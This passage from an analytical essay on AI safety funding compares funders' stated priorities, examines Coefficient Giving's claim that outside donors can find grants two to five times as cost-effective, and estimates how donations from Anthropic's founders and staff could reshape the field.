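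Funders also differ in what the law lets them fund. American law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from funding election campaigns and severely restricts their funding of lobbying. Individuals and companies can fund both. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Coefficient Giving has said that it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was glad AISTOF had already been funding some of that work independently. AISTOF gave away about $15 million in 2025, so a funder doesn't have to be large to partly make up for a larger one's mistake.

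Stated priorities differ too, though they fit Models A and B only loosely.

| Funder | Published aims | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security, governance, training people | Both |
| OpenAI Foundation | Biological and cyber defence, safer models, effects on young people | Both, without concentrated power |
| Longview | A fund for frontier AI and another for digital minds | Unclear |
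| Macroscopic | Misuse by malevolent people, conflict involving AI, AI welfare | Mostly B |
| Astralis | International cooperation, and governance in Europe and Asia | Mostly B |
| SFF | Off-switches, speed limits, liability laws, veto committees | A's danger, B's methods |
| Schmidt Sciences | Academic research on trustworthy AI and interpretability | Mostly A |
| GTR | Loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons, concentrated power | Both |

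The SFF row reflects Tallinn's published priorities and shows a weakness in the two-model scheme, because a donor can fear losing control of AI and still think the best remedy is a law. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* supports placing Macroscopic nearer to B, since the post lists computing policy and information security as ways to stop malevolent people from misusing AI. OpenAI describes the OpenAI Foundation's model safety work as independent testing, industry standards and basic research, which could serve either model of risk. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has joined the foundation's board, which may move the foundation towards A.

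The three funders with a fairly clear leaning, Macroscopic, Astralis and Schmidt Sciences, account for only 12 per cent of the money expected in 2026. The rest comes from funders that support both kinds of work or don't say which kind they support. A foundation trying to balance the field's totals can't work them out from funders' published aims and would need to sort the grants one by one.

Coefficient Giving gives to both sides and has more than half the money, so in the two-field model it would set the balance between them. If it adjusts its grants to what others do, the smaller funders' opinions about Models A and B may affect which projects get money but have little effect on how the field's total is divided. Its advice to other donors gives some idea of how it responds to them.

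### Grants worth two to five times as much

In October 2025, shortly before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy appealed for more donors. The appeal, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), says that the organization can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding.

If a dollar in one of Good Ventures' marginal grants is worth 1, a gift that only replaces Good Ventures' money is also worth 1 per dollar, however good the project is, as with GiveWell's mosquito nets. By the formula for displaced money, a gift to a project worth 5 per dollar yields less than 2 per dollar once the funging rate passes 0.75. So if the estimate covers the whole effect of a gift, it implies that these grants displace fairly little of Good Ventures' money.

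Coefficient Giving published no calculation showing whether its estimate covers only the projects themselves or already allows for funging. If it covers only the projects, donors still have to adjust for funging, and a rate of 0.7 would reduce a value of 2 to 5 to between 1.3 and 2.2.

Its reasons mostly point to low funging. Good Ventures won't support some projects, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy, so a gift to them displaces none of Good Ventures' money. Other projects need a particular kind of donor. A group working on European policy is more persuasive if its funders are recognisably European, and the same is true of right-of-centre groups with right-of-centre funders. Outside donors may also spot projects that Good Ventures has overlooked.

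Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Coefficient Giving says that this can create an implicit match, in which a dollar from someone else leads Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. By the earlier formula for matched gifts, the gift is then worth 2V(X) − 1, so V(X), the value of the project, must be 1.5 for the gift to be worth 2, and 3 for the gift to be worth 5.

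Such a match enlarges a hedge, whereas the hedges described earlier were cancelled. If H moves $10 million from alignment to governance groups that are at their limit for Good Ventures' money, Good Ventures can add another $10 million. Governance then gains $20 million. Alignment loses H's $10 million, and up to $10 million more if Good Ventures takes the money from its alignment grants.

Coefficient Giving's remaining reason is that the field as a whole has too little money. This is a good reason to give to AI safety, but it can't explain the 2-to-5-times figure, because the shortage also raises the value of Good Ventures' marginal grants.

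The gap is evidence about funging. If donors quickly moved their money to the best remaining projects, they would fund these first, and the advantage would shrink towards 1. Coefficient Giving could still find such grants, which suggests that other funders were not making up for Good Ventures' restrictions, or not fast enough. But the outside donors may well displace one another. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 of them on AI safety, and if two receive the same recommendation, the second may find the project already fully funded.

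The figure warrants caution because it comes from an organisation that was recruiting donors, and it describes the grants that organisation picks out for them, not a typical gift. It is also more than a year old. Good Ventures' giving has grown a great deal since then, which should weaken its marginal grants and raise the ratio. But new funders have arrived, and they may have funded some of the best projects that Good Ventures left.

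### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

The next large group of donors will probably come from Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money, all of them in Anthropic stock:

- Anthropic has put shares worth about $74 billion into a fund that it owns.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares from the company.
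- The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their own shares, or $112 billion at the offer price.

The employee figures assume a share price of about $95. At the $87.64 price on 23 November, the first two sources were worth about $144 billion together, $12 billion less than four days earlier. The founders can revoke their pledges, which are not legally binding. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' shares stay locked for up to a year. After that, money can sit indefinitely in donor-advised funds.

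Nobody knows how much of the $144 billion will go to AI safety. Anthropic's first gifts from a separate $50 million commitment went to a food bank and other local causes in and around San Francisco, and it has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. Its staff are also hearing from charities that work on global health and animal welfare. But if even 1 per cent of the $144 billion went to AI safety each year, that would be $1.44 billion, more than three-quarters of the total in Manifund's table for 2026.

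How much independence this would add depends on who chooses the grants. The table adds $1.44 billion to the 2026 figures in different ways.

| Who directs the new money | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving directs all of it | 1.8 |
| One new foundation | 3.4 |
| 1,440 donors with $1 million each, all choosing alone | 9.6 |

The arrangement in the first row would return the field to the concentration of 2025, with far more money at stake, and is the easiest for busy people who have just become rich. AsiaOne singles out Coefficient Giving as the organisation best placed to handle these donations. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving appointed a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists. The last row is just as unrealistic, because few employees will have time to investigate projects themselves, and many will ask the same colleagues what to support.

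These donors would bring knowledge of how AI companies build and test their systems, which many grantmakers lack. But they share an employer, and their charitable budgets rise and fall with its share price. They are therefore promising funders of technical work under Model A, but less suited to funding work under Model B that would limit the power of AI companies, including Anthropic. The fund that Anthropic itself owns has the clearest conflict of interest.

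Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid a similar conflict. By default, when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither gains from the policies it supports. Anthropic's staff could do something comparable by selling their shares early and letting people outside the company choose the grants. Astralis would still have to decline their gifts, because its rule covers AI companies' employees as well as the companies.
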